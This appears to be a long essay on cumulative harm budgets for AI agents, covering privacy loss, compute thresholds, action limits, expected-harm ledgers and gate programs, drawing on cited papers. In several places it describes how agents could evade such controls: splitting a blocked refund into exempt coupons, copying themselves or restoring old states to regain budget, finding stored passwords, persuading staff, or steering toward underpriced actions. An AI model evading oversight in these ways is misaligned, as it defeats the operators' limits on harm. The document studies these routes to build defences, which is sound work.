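A survey method from 1965 shows how this works. Suppose an employer uses it to ask staff whether they have ever stolen from the company. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A thief says "yes" with probability 3/4, and an honest person with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from a thief, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the employer thought there was a 50% chance that someone was a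 thief, a "yes" should raise that to 75%.

If the employer asks again and the person flips new coins, a thief says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest person with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, and the employer's suspicion rises to 90%. Ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total privacy loss is 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a series of releases with losses ε₁, ε₂ and so on has a total loss of at most the sum of those losses.

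Differential privacy therefore meets the second condition. It also meets the first, because the designer fixes ε in advance by choosing how much noise to add. A web standard for measuring advertising already enforces such a cap. *Big Bird* (2025) describes how the user's browser keeps a local privacy budget and deducts the privacy loss from it before sending a report about which adverts the user saw. Once the budget runs out, the browser sends blank reports.

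The third condition is harder to meet because the risk to a person grows exponentially with ε, so a total soon stops being informative. According to Küchler and colleagues, above an ε of about 7 the guarantee no longer meaningfully limits what the best-informed attacker could learn. At ε = 7, one result could raise that attacker's confidence in a suspicion from 50% to 99.9%, so a cap of 70 would provide almost no protection.

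The bound also describes the worst case, which may be far from the typical one. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) applies the survey method to a choice among 3,790 emoji. With the same ε of 1.1, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. Reporting the right one three times in four, as in the yes-or-no survey, would require an ε of about 9.3. Cyffers still defends the measure, arguing that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method and that rival measures often fail when someone combines two releases.

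People can also report a lower ε by not counting all of the privacy loss. Cyffers criticises researchers who train a model on public data, count only the private data they add later, and report a small ε even when the two sets overlap. Another way is to choose a narrow *unit of privacy*, the thing the guarantee protects. If a company protects each month of a person's data separately at ε = 1, the monthly figure looks like a cap but is a rate limit, because someone who uses the service for five years may reach a total ε of 60. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that public registries now list the ε values of real systems but don't always label the unit clearly.

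An AI agent could answer questions about a customer database under such a cap if a separate program added noise to each statistic and counted its privacy loss against the cap before releasing it. The cap would cover only those noisy answers. If the agent emailed the raw records to an outsider, as in the customer feedback example earlier, no finite ε would describe the loss, so the operator has to forbid that act.

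### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn which new words and emoji its customers typed, but it did not say how much privacy loss it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked this out by examining the software on Mac computers, and published their results in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). The table shows the settings they found for the four uses Apple announced first.

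| Type of data | ε per item | Items a day | ε a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

(Macs did not yet collect the app links, so their real maximum was 6 a day. On iPhones, which had slightly older settings, it was 14.)

Each item had a reasonable ε, but the software added to the allowance every day and set no lifetime limit. At 16 a day, the permitted privacy loss after a year was 5,840. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could send 20 over the next two days if they typed in ten languages. The system was a token bucket with no maximum size, like the older American rule for radiation workers.

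The sum is an upper bound that applies to someone who can link all of one person's reports. Apple says it attaches no identifiers to the reports, which makes linking them harder. This protects users, but it is separate from the mathematical guarantee. Küchler and colleagues cite later research showing that repeated observations could reveal sensitive information from Apple's data collection.

Apple has since published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers the 2017 versions of its software. Each report has an ε of 2 or 4, and each feature can send one or two reports a day. If every feature reached its limit, the total ε would be between 30 and 38 a day, depending on whether two of them share an allowance. Apple became more open about the losses but did not reduce the permitted total. It sets no lifetime limit in the document, though it says it deletes the data after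 at most 18 months. Deletion limits how many old reports a future attacker could combine, but it can't undo what someone has already learned from them.

A later Apple post describes using the technique to find popular requests for AI-generated emoji. Phones send deliberately unreliable answers about whether they have seen a phrase, and Apple can discover the phrase only if hundreds of people use it. The post doesn't give an ε or a lifetime limit.

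Apple would have collected less data under a strict lifetime cap. If each report used 4 of a phone's lifetime cap of 8, the phone could send two reports and then nothing more. Küchler and colleagues note that a company that wants to keep collecting data under a finite cap generally has to stop collecting from users whose budget has run out and bring in new ones, much as nuclear plants replaced workers who had reached their dose limit. This is easier with a large customer base. A company with 100 million users could collect about 270,000 reports every day for a year without asking anyone twice.

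### Computation

Regulators can count computation more easily than almost anything else about AI. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Both *training* a model (building it from data) and *inference* (running the finished model to answer users) take a huge number of FLOP.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the provider must then notify the European Commission but can contest the classification, and that the Commission can revise the threshold. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued include two ways to estimate the number, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. A common rule of thumb of the second kind multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the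 number of pieces of text it learned from, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, this gives

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A company can do that sum before it trains the model, so computation meets the first condition. It also meets the second.

The Act's threshold applies to a cumulative amount of computation, but it is not a cap. A company that passes it takes on extra duties, such as documentation and risk management, but may train the model for as long as it likes. The count also starts again with each model. Ten models that each took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use nine times the threshold in total, and none would reach it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.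 Those powers make the duties easier to enforce but don't cap computation.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes two limits to prevent *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation behind any model's output and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at the speed limit would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, so the speed limit serves a separate purpose, which is to restrict how much computation an already trained system can do in an hour.

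Aguirre would enforce both limits partly through the chips. A regulator could license a chip for a small amount of computation and require new permission when that ran out, so the chip would stop before it exceeded a limit. Only a few companies make and operate such chips, so compliance is easier to check than it is on farms around the Chesapeake Bay.

The difficulty is again the third condition. A weather forecast and the design of a virus may take the same number of operations. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would in three years allow models as capable as those that would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre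 for the Governance of AI, recommends using training computation only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

Counting only training also misses much of the computing that companies do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI answers about 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, about 70 times the European threshold for training.

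Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Bedi, of the University of Central Florida, propose tradable allowances for inference. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they exempt training so as not to hold back research. Each year a company would receive free allowances for electrical power:

allowances = its own computation × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

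Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation. Each company receives 100 allowances. The efficient company needs only 80 and can sell 20, while the wasteful one needs 120 and has to buy 20. If both double their computation, each receives 200 allowances. The scheme rewards efficiency, but the cap grows with the industry. Even if the number of allowances were fixed, the scheme would be a yearly rate limit, not a cumulative cap, and more efficient chips would let companies perform more operations within it.

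Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under their system, because the price of an allowance adds to the cost of each operation. In their model, if an allowance costs as much as the operation, computation can fall by 29%. But they assume in the proof that each company's allowances are fixed. If allowances rise in step with use, as the formula implies, a company exactly at the benchmark gets back every allowance it spends and has no reason to cut. That may not matter for a policy about efficiency, but it means the scheme can't serve as a limit on accumulated harm.

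### The number of autonomous actions

Actions are closer to harm than computation is, because a model that only calculates hasn't yet affected anyone. In his position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo argues for limiting how many actions an agent may take before a human has to step in. The paper is about the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, and he presents the proposal as a starting point for research.

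Osogami thinks limits on training won't be enough, because agents gain much of their ability to plan from inference. Limits on inference have problems too, because several copies of an agent can work on a task in parallel, an agent can store its results and reuse them later, and one that keeps learning blurs the line between training and inference. Actions are easier to see. Developers can leave obviously dangerous ones off the agent's list of permitted actions, and a limit on actions then deals with dangerous combinations of the rest.

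The limit would start low and rise with experience. Once there was enough evidence that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carried very low risk, regulators would allow 100. A developer would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for shorter sequences. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

Counting actions meets the first two conditions and doesn't require anyone to model the outside world, but its link to harm is weaker. Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence isn't a direct measure of risk, but argues that a longer one gives an agent more ways to do damage. That is plausible, but a payment of a million euros counts the same as a web search, and an agent could write a program that sends a thousand emails and run it as a single action. Osogami would let developers define what counts as an action, subject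 to a regulator's review, and developers would have an interest in a definition that keeps the count low.

Testing would also provide little evidence. Even with only ten possible actions, there are ten billion different ten-step sequences, so testers could try only a small sample. If the count returns to zero after each human check, the limit is a fixed window that resets on approval instead of at midnight. It limits what an agent can do unsupervised, but not what it does over its lifetime.

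### Expected harm

The most direct approach is to charge for the harm itself. *Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros and a separate 0.1% chance of losing 500,000, the charge is

0.01 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 500,000 = 600 euros

This meets the third condition by definition, but only if the probabilities are right. Suppose an action might cause a disaster costing 100 million euros. One expert puts the chance at one in 10,000, and another at one in a million. The charge is then 10,000 euros or 100, so a cap of 50,000 euros allows five such actions or 500. Airlines and nuclear plants can use decades of operating records to narrow such a range, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI system. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates the best basis for decisions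 in theory, but too unreliable in practice to be the only one. They also warn that a formal threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

The *Delegation Risk Framework*, a website with no named author, applies nearly every part of the carbon budget to AI. In *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, it recommends that policymakers set an acceptable total for "delegation risk", the risk people take on when they hand work to AI systems. They would then divide that total among sectors, organisations, systems and components, in that order. Organisations could trade permits, and the cap would tighten over time. For a company that wants to start now, the framework suggests a limit of "$X/month", cut by 10% a year.

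A monthly limit is a rate limit, but the yearly cut changes the result. Suppose the limit starts at $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million in the first year. If the company cuts it by 10% every year for ever, the total is

1.2 + 1.08 + 0.972 + … = 1.2 ÷ 0.1 = $12 million

A rate limit that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage adds up to a cumulative cap. If the company stops cutting after ten years, the total grows without limit. The framework says companies shouldn't loosen their budgets without justification, but it doesn't prohibit them from pausing the cuts.

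Two other parts of the carbon budget transfer badly to AI. Climate scientists can work back from a temperature limit to a number of tonnes, using the figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. The framework has no equivalent figure and leaves the acceptable total to a policy decision. Trading is also a problem because it can change who bears the risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but if a bank sells permits to a hospital, the risk moves from account holders to patients. By the framework's own account, risk is harder to measure than emissions, and it is often unclear whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be charged for it. A companion page, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, calls verification the weakest link in AI safety.

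In *CENTRY* (November 2026), Bonny Banerjee, an independent scholar, and Geetha Raju, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, propose a system of the same name, meant to replace some of the expert judgement with continuous monitoring. They set separate budgets for the expected harm from an AI system's data, hardware and model. The monitor can't see inside the AI system, so it predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and uses any difference between the prediction and what happens to update its estimate of the risk from each component. If a component seems too risky, the monitor can restrict it, for example by withdrawing a dataset or reducing the available computing power.

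These "budgets" limit the level of risk at each moment, so expected harm can still build up over the years. The estimates also depend on a model trained to link kinds of behaviour to kinds of risk. Banerjee and Raju suggest training it on past incidents, audits and controlled experiments, and admit that there may be little of this data at first. CENTRY could usefully warn an operator that something has changed, but a cumulative cap would need a separate running total.

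### Can unlike harms share one cap?

A cap on total harm may be a mistake even with perfect estimates, because a leaked medical record, a lost payment and a broken leg have no natural common unit. The weighting factors used to calculate effective dose avoid most of this problem, since they convert different exposures into roughly the same thing, a risk of cancer. For AI, somebody would have to decide how many leaked records equal a broken leg. An operator could then reduce lost payments and use the room this leaves in the cap to leak more records.

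Harms from AI can also share a cause. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of sending 1,000 euros to the wrong account today. The expected loss is 1,000 euros, whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of losing more than 10,000 euros is about one in 100 million. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, there is a 0.1% chance of losing 1 million euros. Expected losses still add up correctly, but the total doesn't distinguish a risk of minor losses from a risk of one that could bankrupt the company.

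Adding up harms doesn't work when they interact. If one agent reveals a customer's date of birth and another reveals the name of the customer's first school, each disclosure may do little damage alone, but together they might let a thief into the customer's bank account. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* therefore calls for explicit rules on how risks combine, like those in nuclear safety. Engineers add the probabilities of two faults if either can cause an accident, and multiply them if it takes both. For two independent faults with a 1% chance each, the risk of an accident is about 2% if either is enough and 0.01% if it takes both. But if the faults have the same cause, the chance of both could be as high as 1%.

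The best reply is to set separate caps for separate harms. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators and companies have to choose the type of risk before they can decide how much of it to accept. Küchler and colleagues found that even within privacy, a single ε for a whole organisation doesn't work, because a value suited to training a model is far too loose for publishing a simple count. Their system requires each release to satisfy many limits at once, including some for particular kinds of data.

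For a company's AI agent, the list might look like this:

| Harm | What the cap counts | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | euros paid out | 1 million in total |
| Loss of privacy through statistics | ε per customer | 5 in total |
| Loss of data | files deleted without a backup | 20 in total |
| Leak of raw confidential records | nothing | forbidden |

If each kind of damage has its own cap, nobody has to decide what a deleted file is worth in euros, and the agent can't offset more of one kind of damage with less of another. As with token buckets, the company can add a shared limit for all copies of the agent.

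This answers the objection about unlike harms, but only partly the one about connected harms. An agent might stay within every limit while a small leak and a small payment together make a fraud possible. Long lists are also hard to manage. Küchler and colleagues had to write software to generate the rules and remove redundant ones, because every release must be checked against the earlier releases that each rule covers.

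Separate caps also leave out any harm that nobody listed or that has no usable unit. The most serious example is loss of control over a very capable system. Nobody can measure how much each action would add to that harm before it is taken, and then keep a running total. Limits on computation or autonomous actions are a crude way to address this kind of harm, but a regulator can check them.

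## Writing a running total into an AI specification

Once a company has decided what to count, such as euros paid out or files deleted, it can write a cap into its agent's specification. The rule "no single payment exceeds 100 euros" leaves the total unlimited because it applies to each payment separately. To fix this, the designer adds the remaining budget to the system's *state*, the facts each decision can depend on, and has a program check that budget before every action.

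### The rule and its proof

Call the cap B and the remaining budget b, which starts out equal to B. A *gate*, a simple program that the agent can't alter, stands between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, the gate follows three steps:

1. Estimate ĉ, an upper bound on what the action could cost (zero or more).
2. If ĉ is larger than b, refuse the action.
3. Otherwise, subtract ĉ from b and let the action go ahead.

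Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that under this rule the charges never add up to more than B. The proof is a short induction. At the start, the charges total zero and b equals B, so together they make B. A refusal changes neither. An approved action moves ĉ out of b and into the charges, so the two still make B, and b can't fall below zero because the gate approved the action only if ĉ ≤ b. If both facts hold before a step, they therefore hold after it, and so they hold at every step:

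total charges = B − b ≤ B

The proof covers runs of any length and requires no assumptions about how the agent behaves. The value of b carries over, so the count doesn't restart as it does when an operator renews a proof every fifty steps.

So far this is only a fact about bookkeeping. Limiting real harm takes one more premise, that the true cost c of each approved action is no more than its charge. Then

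c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … ≤ B

Mohammadi separates the two results in the same way. A ledger can always enforce the limit on charges, but the limit on actual losses depends on getting the prices right.

The amount each action adds to the running total is usually an estimate, and some estimates will be too low. If there is a 99% chance that every estimate in a run is high enough, there is at least a 99% chance that the real total stays within B. For a run of 1,000 actions, the designer can achieve this by ensuring that each estimate has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being too low.

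The gate has to subtract the charge before the action takes place. If two agents share a budget of 5 and both check it before either charge is subtracted, each could use 4, for a total of 8. Mohammadi's ledger therefore checks the budget and reserves the charge in one indivisible operation. It does this for the agent, its task and the whole organisation, and rejects the charge if it would exceed any of the three limits.

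### When the harm decays

For a harm that clears over time, the gate tracks the stock S and approves an action only if

S′ = (1 − δ)S + ĉ ≤ S_max

where S′ is the stock after the step. If the gate refuses, the stock simply decays. A stock that starts at or below S_max therefore stays there, by the same induction. With δ = 0 and S_max = B, this is the first rule again, because S is then the part of the budget already used.

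Suppose an agent proposes one action a day for five days, and the actions could delete up to 4, 5, 4, 1 and 3 files that have no backup. The cap is 10 deleted files in total. Now suppose the actions could instead create up to 4, 5, 4, 1 and 3 follow-up jobs for human staff, who clear a fifth of the backlog each day. The backlog starts at zero and may not exceed 10 jobs.

| Day | Charge ĉ | File budget before | Files | Backlog if approved | Jobs |
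|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | approve | 4.0 | approve |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | approve | 8.2 | approve |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | refuse | 10.6 | refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | approve | 6.2 | approve |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | refuse | 8.0 | approve |

The agent can delete at most 10 files in total, but it can create 13 jobs in the same five days and keep creating more. If the backlog reached 10, the gate would allow two new jobs a day, which is the rate limit δ·S_max derived earlier.

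The decaying version also requires that the harm clear at least as fast as δ. If the staff clear only a tenth of the backlog each day, the true backlog on day 5 is 10.2 jobs, over the limit, while the ledger shows 8.0. A designer who is unsure of the decay rate should use the lowest plausible value.

### A limit on the average

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system must also keep its expected total "cost", a measure of unwanted outcomes, within a limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward, and raises the penalty until the average cost falls within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a version for language models, Safe RLHF, which makes a model as helpful as possible while keeping harm within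 a limit.

An agent can meet a limit of 10 on average and still exceed it in half its runs, if those runs total 20 and the rest total 0. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a simulated balancing task, where systems trained with an average limit prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

A ledger that charges expected harm limits only the expected total, so actual harm can still exceed the cap. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *CASEL* that the expected total stays within the cap if each charge is at least the action's expected harm, given what is known at the time. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing 100,000 euros, so the gate charges 1,000. A cap of 10,000 euros then allows ten such payments, with an almost 10% chance of losing 100,000 euros or more. If the gate charged the worst-case loss instead,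 it would refuse the first payment.

### A limit on every run

Sootla and colleagues aim for a stronger result, a total that stays within the budget with probability one. They give the system the remaining budget as part of its state, and make the cost of the task infinite once the budget falls below zero. Any strategy with even a small chance of overspending then has an infinite expected cost. So if some strategy has a finite expected cost, the one with the lowest expected cost stays within the budget.

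Showing b to the agent as well as the gate lets the agent save its budget for the actions that matter. When Sootla and colleagues removed b from the state in the balancing task, the trained system became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and did the task worse. Because the starting budget is a number in the state, one trained system can also work under many different caps.

Training only approximates the theorem, because computers can't handle an infinite penalty and the researchers used a large one instead, such as 200 points. With that penalty, a shortcut with a 1% chance of causing an overrun is still worth taking if it saves more than two points. Much larger penalties caused numerical problems and a few more violations. The method also doesn't prevent overruns during training, while the system is still learning how much of the budget each action uses. *Effects of Safety State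 Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds to reduce these overruns.

The formulas in *Sauté RL* also allow a discount, a common convenience in reinforcement learning that makes later harm count for less. This would be a serious flaw in a cumulative cap. If each step counts for 99% of the one before, an agent can do one unit of harm at every step forever and its discounted total will never exceed 100. Sootla and colleagues switched the discount off in their experiments.

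*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model's answers. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, counts as an action. Another model scores the text for harmfulness, and a tracker subtracts the scores from a budget of 10. The paper's program, InferenceGuard, generates several continuations at a time, rejects those that seem likely to exceed the budget and keeps the best of those that remain.

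Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version stays within the budget with probability one. The version they built kept 91.04% of answers within it for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had some. The theorem is about the best possible strategy, but the program searches a limited number of continuations and relies partly on a trained predictor. The budget is also a fixed window rather than a lifetime cap because it restarts with every answer, so a thousand answers that each stay within 10 could add up to 10,000.

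### A price before each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance, where a company sets money aside for each risk it takes on. Chen's gate works in three stages:

- *Quote.* The gate translates the agent's proposal into a standard form and compares it with a harmless substitute fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft. The price, or reserve, is the estimated extra loss from acting, plus an allowance for error.
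- *Bind.* If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and issues a permit for that exact action. If not, it carries out the substitute or asks a human.
- *Commit.* The program that holds the passwords checks the permit. If the relevant data has changed since the quote, the permit is void and the gate has to price the action again or use the substitute.

The operator also chooses an acceptable chance of error for the whole run and divides it among the actions. With 5% spread over 200 actions, each reserve may have at most a one in 4,000 chance of being too low. This gives at least a 95% chance that losses stay within the reserves throughout the run.

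| Method | What stays within B | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | the average over many runs | conditions like those in training |
| Budget in the state | every run, in theory | finding the best strategy |
| Reserve before each action | the charges, always; the losses, with a stated probability | prices that are high enough |

The best basis for a cap seems to be assigning each action an amount that counts toward it, because this doesn't rely on what the agent has learned. It also works with a model that the operator bought from someone else and can't retrain. But the whole difficulty then becomes setting those amounts.

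### What the world model has to supply

In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification is now one line stating that b never falls below zero. The verifier has to check that the gate's code follows the three steps, which takes a proof short enough for a person to read, and that the agent can act only through the gate. The second check is harder, since an agent may find a stored password or persuade an employee to act for it. Neither check requires anyone to understand how the agent reasons.

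The world model has to supply the other premises: charges at least as large as the true effects, a decay rate no faster than the real one, and a complete list of the effects that count. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model overestimate such effects where feasible, and an upper-bound charge does so. They also grade each component by how much safety it provides. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom of their scale. If a cap's charges came from one, the guarantee about real harm would be only as good as the simulator, even if the proof of the cap's arithmetic had the highest grade.

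A capable agent makes the gate's worst underestimates of harm more serious. Suppose the gate counts too little harm for one kind of action in a thousand. An agent that chose at random would rarely take that action, but one trying to finish its work while adding as little as possible to its running total might take it every day. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Zhang and colleagues make the related statistical point that a bound that holds for a set of actions as a whole can fail for those selected from it. Auditors should therefore check the actions the agent uses most, as well as a random sample of possible ones.

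Counting every action as at least one unit toward the cap limits how far modelling errors can compound. If the cap is 1,000 units, the agent can take at most 1,000 actions. If the model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong about each action, the probability of staying safe is at least about 99%, however long the agent runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pursuing a better score. A cap meets this requirement because an agent that has used 300 of its 1,000 euros complies as fully as one that has used none. An instruction to cause as little harm as reasonably possible would never be completely satisfied, which was also the complaint about ALARA.

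### Charging for delayed and unknown effects

Employers count a worker's whole committed radiation dose in the year of the intake, and the same rule suits an agent whose actions have lasting effects. If the agent is about to sign a contract for 500 euros a month over three years, the gate should add all 18,000 euros to the running total at once, because it can't block the contract after the agent signs. If the operator can cancel with three months' notice, the gate can add only 1,500 euros, provided someone reviews the contract before each further month falls due and adds that month's 500 euros then. Similarly, a script that could send 100 emails a night for a year should add 36,500 emails to the total when the agent installs it, unless each night's batch has to pass through the gate.

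The rules for broken chimney monitors suggest how to treat effects that nobody can identify. Mohammadi's ledger counts an unrecognised action at the highest rate of any class it might belong to. Similarly, Chen's gate lists up to five plausible readings of an unclear proposal and uses the highest rate among them. If "clean up the old records" could mean archiving a file or deleting a whole table, the gate counts it as deleting the table. Otherwise an agent could lower its total by being vague. The rule also raises the total for an agent that is honestly confused, but the agent can avoid this by stating exactly what it wants to do. If a proposal matches no known class, there is no rate to apply, and the gate should refuse it.

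Sometimes an agent sends a payment, the connection drops, and no one knows whether the bank received the order. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents under fixed permissions, marks an action whose outcome is unclear as unknown and doesn't automatically resend it. A ledger should likewise keep the charge until the bank confirms what happened. If the agent repeated the order, it might pay twice and record only one charge.

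### Refunds

A refund raises b, so a false one has the same effect as raising the cap. Carbon offsets went wrong largely because sellers could earn credits for reductions that nobody could measure. Mohammadi allows a refund when an agent cancels an action or successfully reverses it, and would audit the charges against receipts. If an agent cancels flights that cost 10,000 euros and the airline promises to return 8,000, the gate should restore 8,000 to b only when the money arrives.

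It is harder to decide whether to refund a charge when the loss doesn't happen. Suppose the gate charges 1,000 euros for an action with a 1% chance of losing that much, and nothing goes wrong. A refund wouldn't break the cap, because any actual loss would still count against it. But the agent could then take the same risk a hundred times, with a 63% chance of at least one loss. Without refunds, a cap of 10,000 euros would stop it after ten actions, which carry about a 10% chance of at least one loss. Such refunds resemble carrying forward Britain's surplus carbon budget, since both let someone use room that existed only by chance.

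Chen's gate does not return unused reserves to the budget. It records the difference between reserves and losses so that the operator can set more accurate reserves later. The budget therefore runs out before actual losses reach the cap, which seems acceptable for irreversible harms. For routine payments that settle within days, returning unused reserves based on bank records would waste less of the cap.

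### Keeping enough to stop safely

Stopping can cause problems. An agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system can't just halt, because someone has to finish the move or undo it. The crews at Fukushima would have faced a worse version of this problem under the old dose limit.

The gate can prevent this by holding back the cost of stopping. Let r′ be an upper bound on what it would cost to stop safely after the proposed action. The gate then approves the action only if

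ĉ + r′ ≤ b

After the action, b − ĉ remains, which is at least r′, so the agent still has enough budget to stop. Suppose 100 units remain, starting the move uses 20, and undoing it halfway would use 90. The gate blocks the move even though 20 units are available, because the remaining 80 wouldn't cover undoing it. This works only if stopping doesn't use more of the budget as the agent waits, which is another premise for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example includes a backup system with its own smaller specification, which takes over when the main system's assumptions fail. The reserved budget covers that kind of backup.

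Refusing useful work can also do harm, and the ledger doesn't include that harm. Chen calls the result in *Foundations* an accounting guarantee and doesn't claim that it improves outcomes overall, since an agent may have no safer alternative or may shift the risk elsewhere. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, adding a budget for each run increased harm for the same amount of checking, because a full ledger diverted checks to low-risk actions late in the run.

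Operators will therefore sometimes want to go over the cap. Mohammadi lets a human authority approve further actions under a separate, recorded allowance, which leaves B unchanged and keeps the exception visible. It would be sensible to fix the size of that allowance in advance, as Japan now does for emergency workers.

### Copies, restarts and new versions

Radiation workers carry their dose from one employer to the next, and an agent's charges likewise need to follow it. If an agent with 10 units left could make three copies of itself that each had 10, the four could use 40. In *Agent libOS*, a process that an agent starts can receive only the same permissions or fewer, and budgets form a hierarchy, so the copies can draw on one shared account.

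Restoring a saved state creates a similar loophole. Suppose an operator saved the agent when it had 80 units left, and it now has 5. Loading the old version shouldn't bring back the other 75, because the harm done since the save remains. Zhang applies this principle to permissions, so restoring an old state doesn't revive a permission the operator has since withdrawn. The simplest way to protect a budget is to store b outside the agent, where copying or restoring the agent can't change it.

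Whether the running total should carry over to a new version of a model is more contentious. If the cap reflects how much damage the company's customers can bear, the total should carry over, because replacing the model doesn't undo the damage already done. The company may argue that the new model has fixed the old one's faults. If tests support that, each of the new model's actions should add less to the total, but the total should not be reset.

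Chen's *Foundations* paper lists other ways to avoid a ledger, such as opening a new session, acting through a related company or using another agent as a go-between. The ledger therefore has to be tied to whoever controls the agents and benefits from their work. That party is easy to specify when one company runs all the agents, but much harder when several companies' agents work together.

### A ceiling on each action

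Even with perfect prices, a cap on the total doesn't prevent a single ruinous act that fits within it. A payment agent capped at a million euros can send the whole million to a fraudster in its first payment, and the proof still holds.

Chen's tests show this happening. The agents worked on a database, and deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. No agent deleted a table with any tested budget up to 6,250. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, removed nearly all the protection. Agents then deleted a table in 53.3% of runs, and the average loss rose to about $947, roughly what it was with no gate.

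The remedy is a ceiling m on each action, so that the gate approves only if ĉ ≤ b and ĉ ≤ m. The proof still holds because the extra condition can only add refusals. B is the most damage the company will accept in total, and m is the most it could absorb from a single action. With a ceiling of 20,000 euros, the payment agent needs at least 50 payments to lose its million. The ceiling shouldn't rise just because the budget does. In Chen's system, the threshold between small and large payments stays fixed however much budget remains.

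An agent can get around a ceiling by splitting one large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, the gate counted a $500 refund as 675 units and blocked it, but counted ten $50 coupons as zero and let them through because each was small enough to be exempt. The corrected rule adds up what each customer receives over a rolling period and counts 1.5 units for every dollar above $50. The first coupon still counts as zero and the other nine count as 75 units each, for the same total of 675. The gate also evaluates the whole set before releasing any of it, so the agent can't send the first few coupons and leave the rest. A ceiling likewise needs a limit on the combined effect of related actions over an hour or a day.

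## What tests on AI agents have found

AI agents have already run up costs that nobody approved. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system from late 2025 in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no spending limit and no rule for when to stop.

### Sixty-three overspent budgets

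In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending by AI agents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Khan searched the fault reports of 21 established projects for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those 110, the 47 that aren't confirmed cases are mostly requests for a spending limit, or admissions by developers that their software lacked a working one. A second person classified the reports independently and agreed with the first 89% of the time.

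The table sorts all 110 reports by main cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent retries a failed step again and again | 27 |
| The software hides or miscounts costs | 22 |
| The input to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data swells | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget | 12 |
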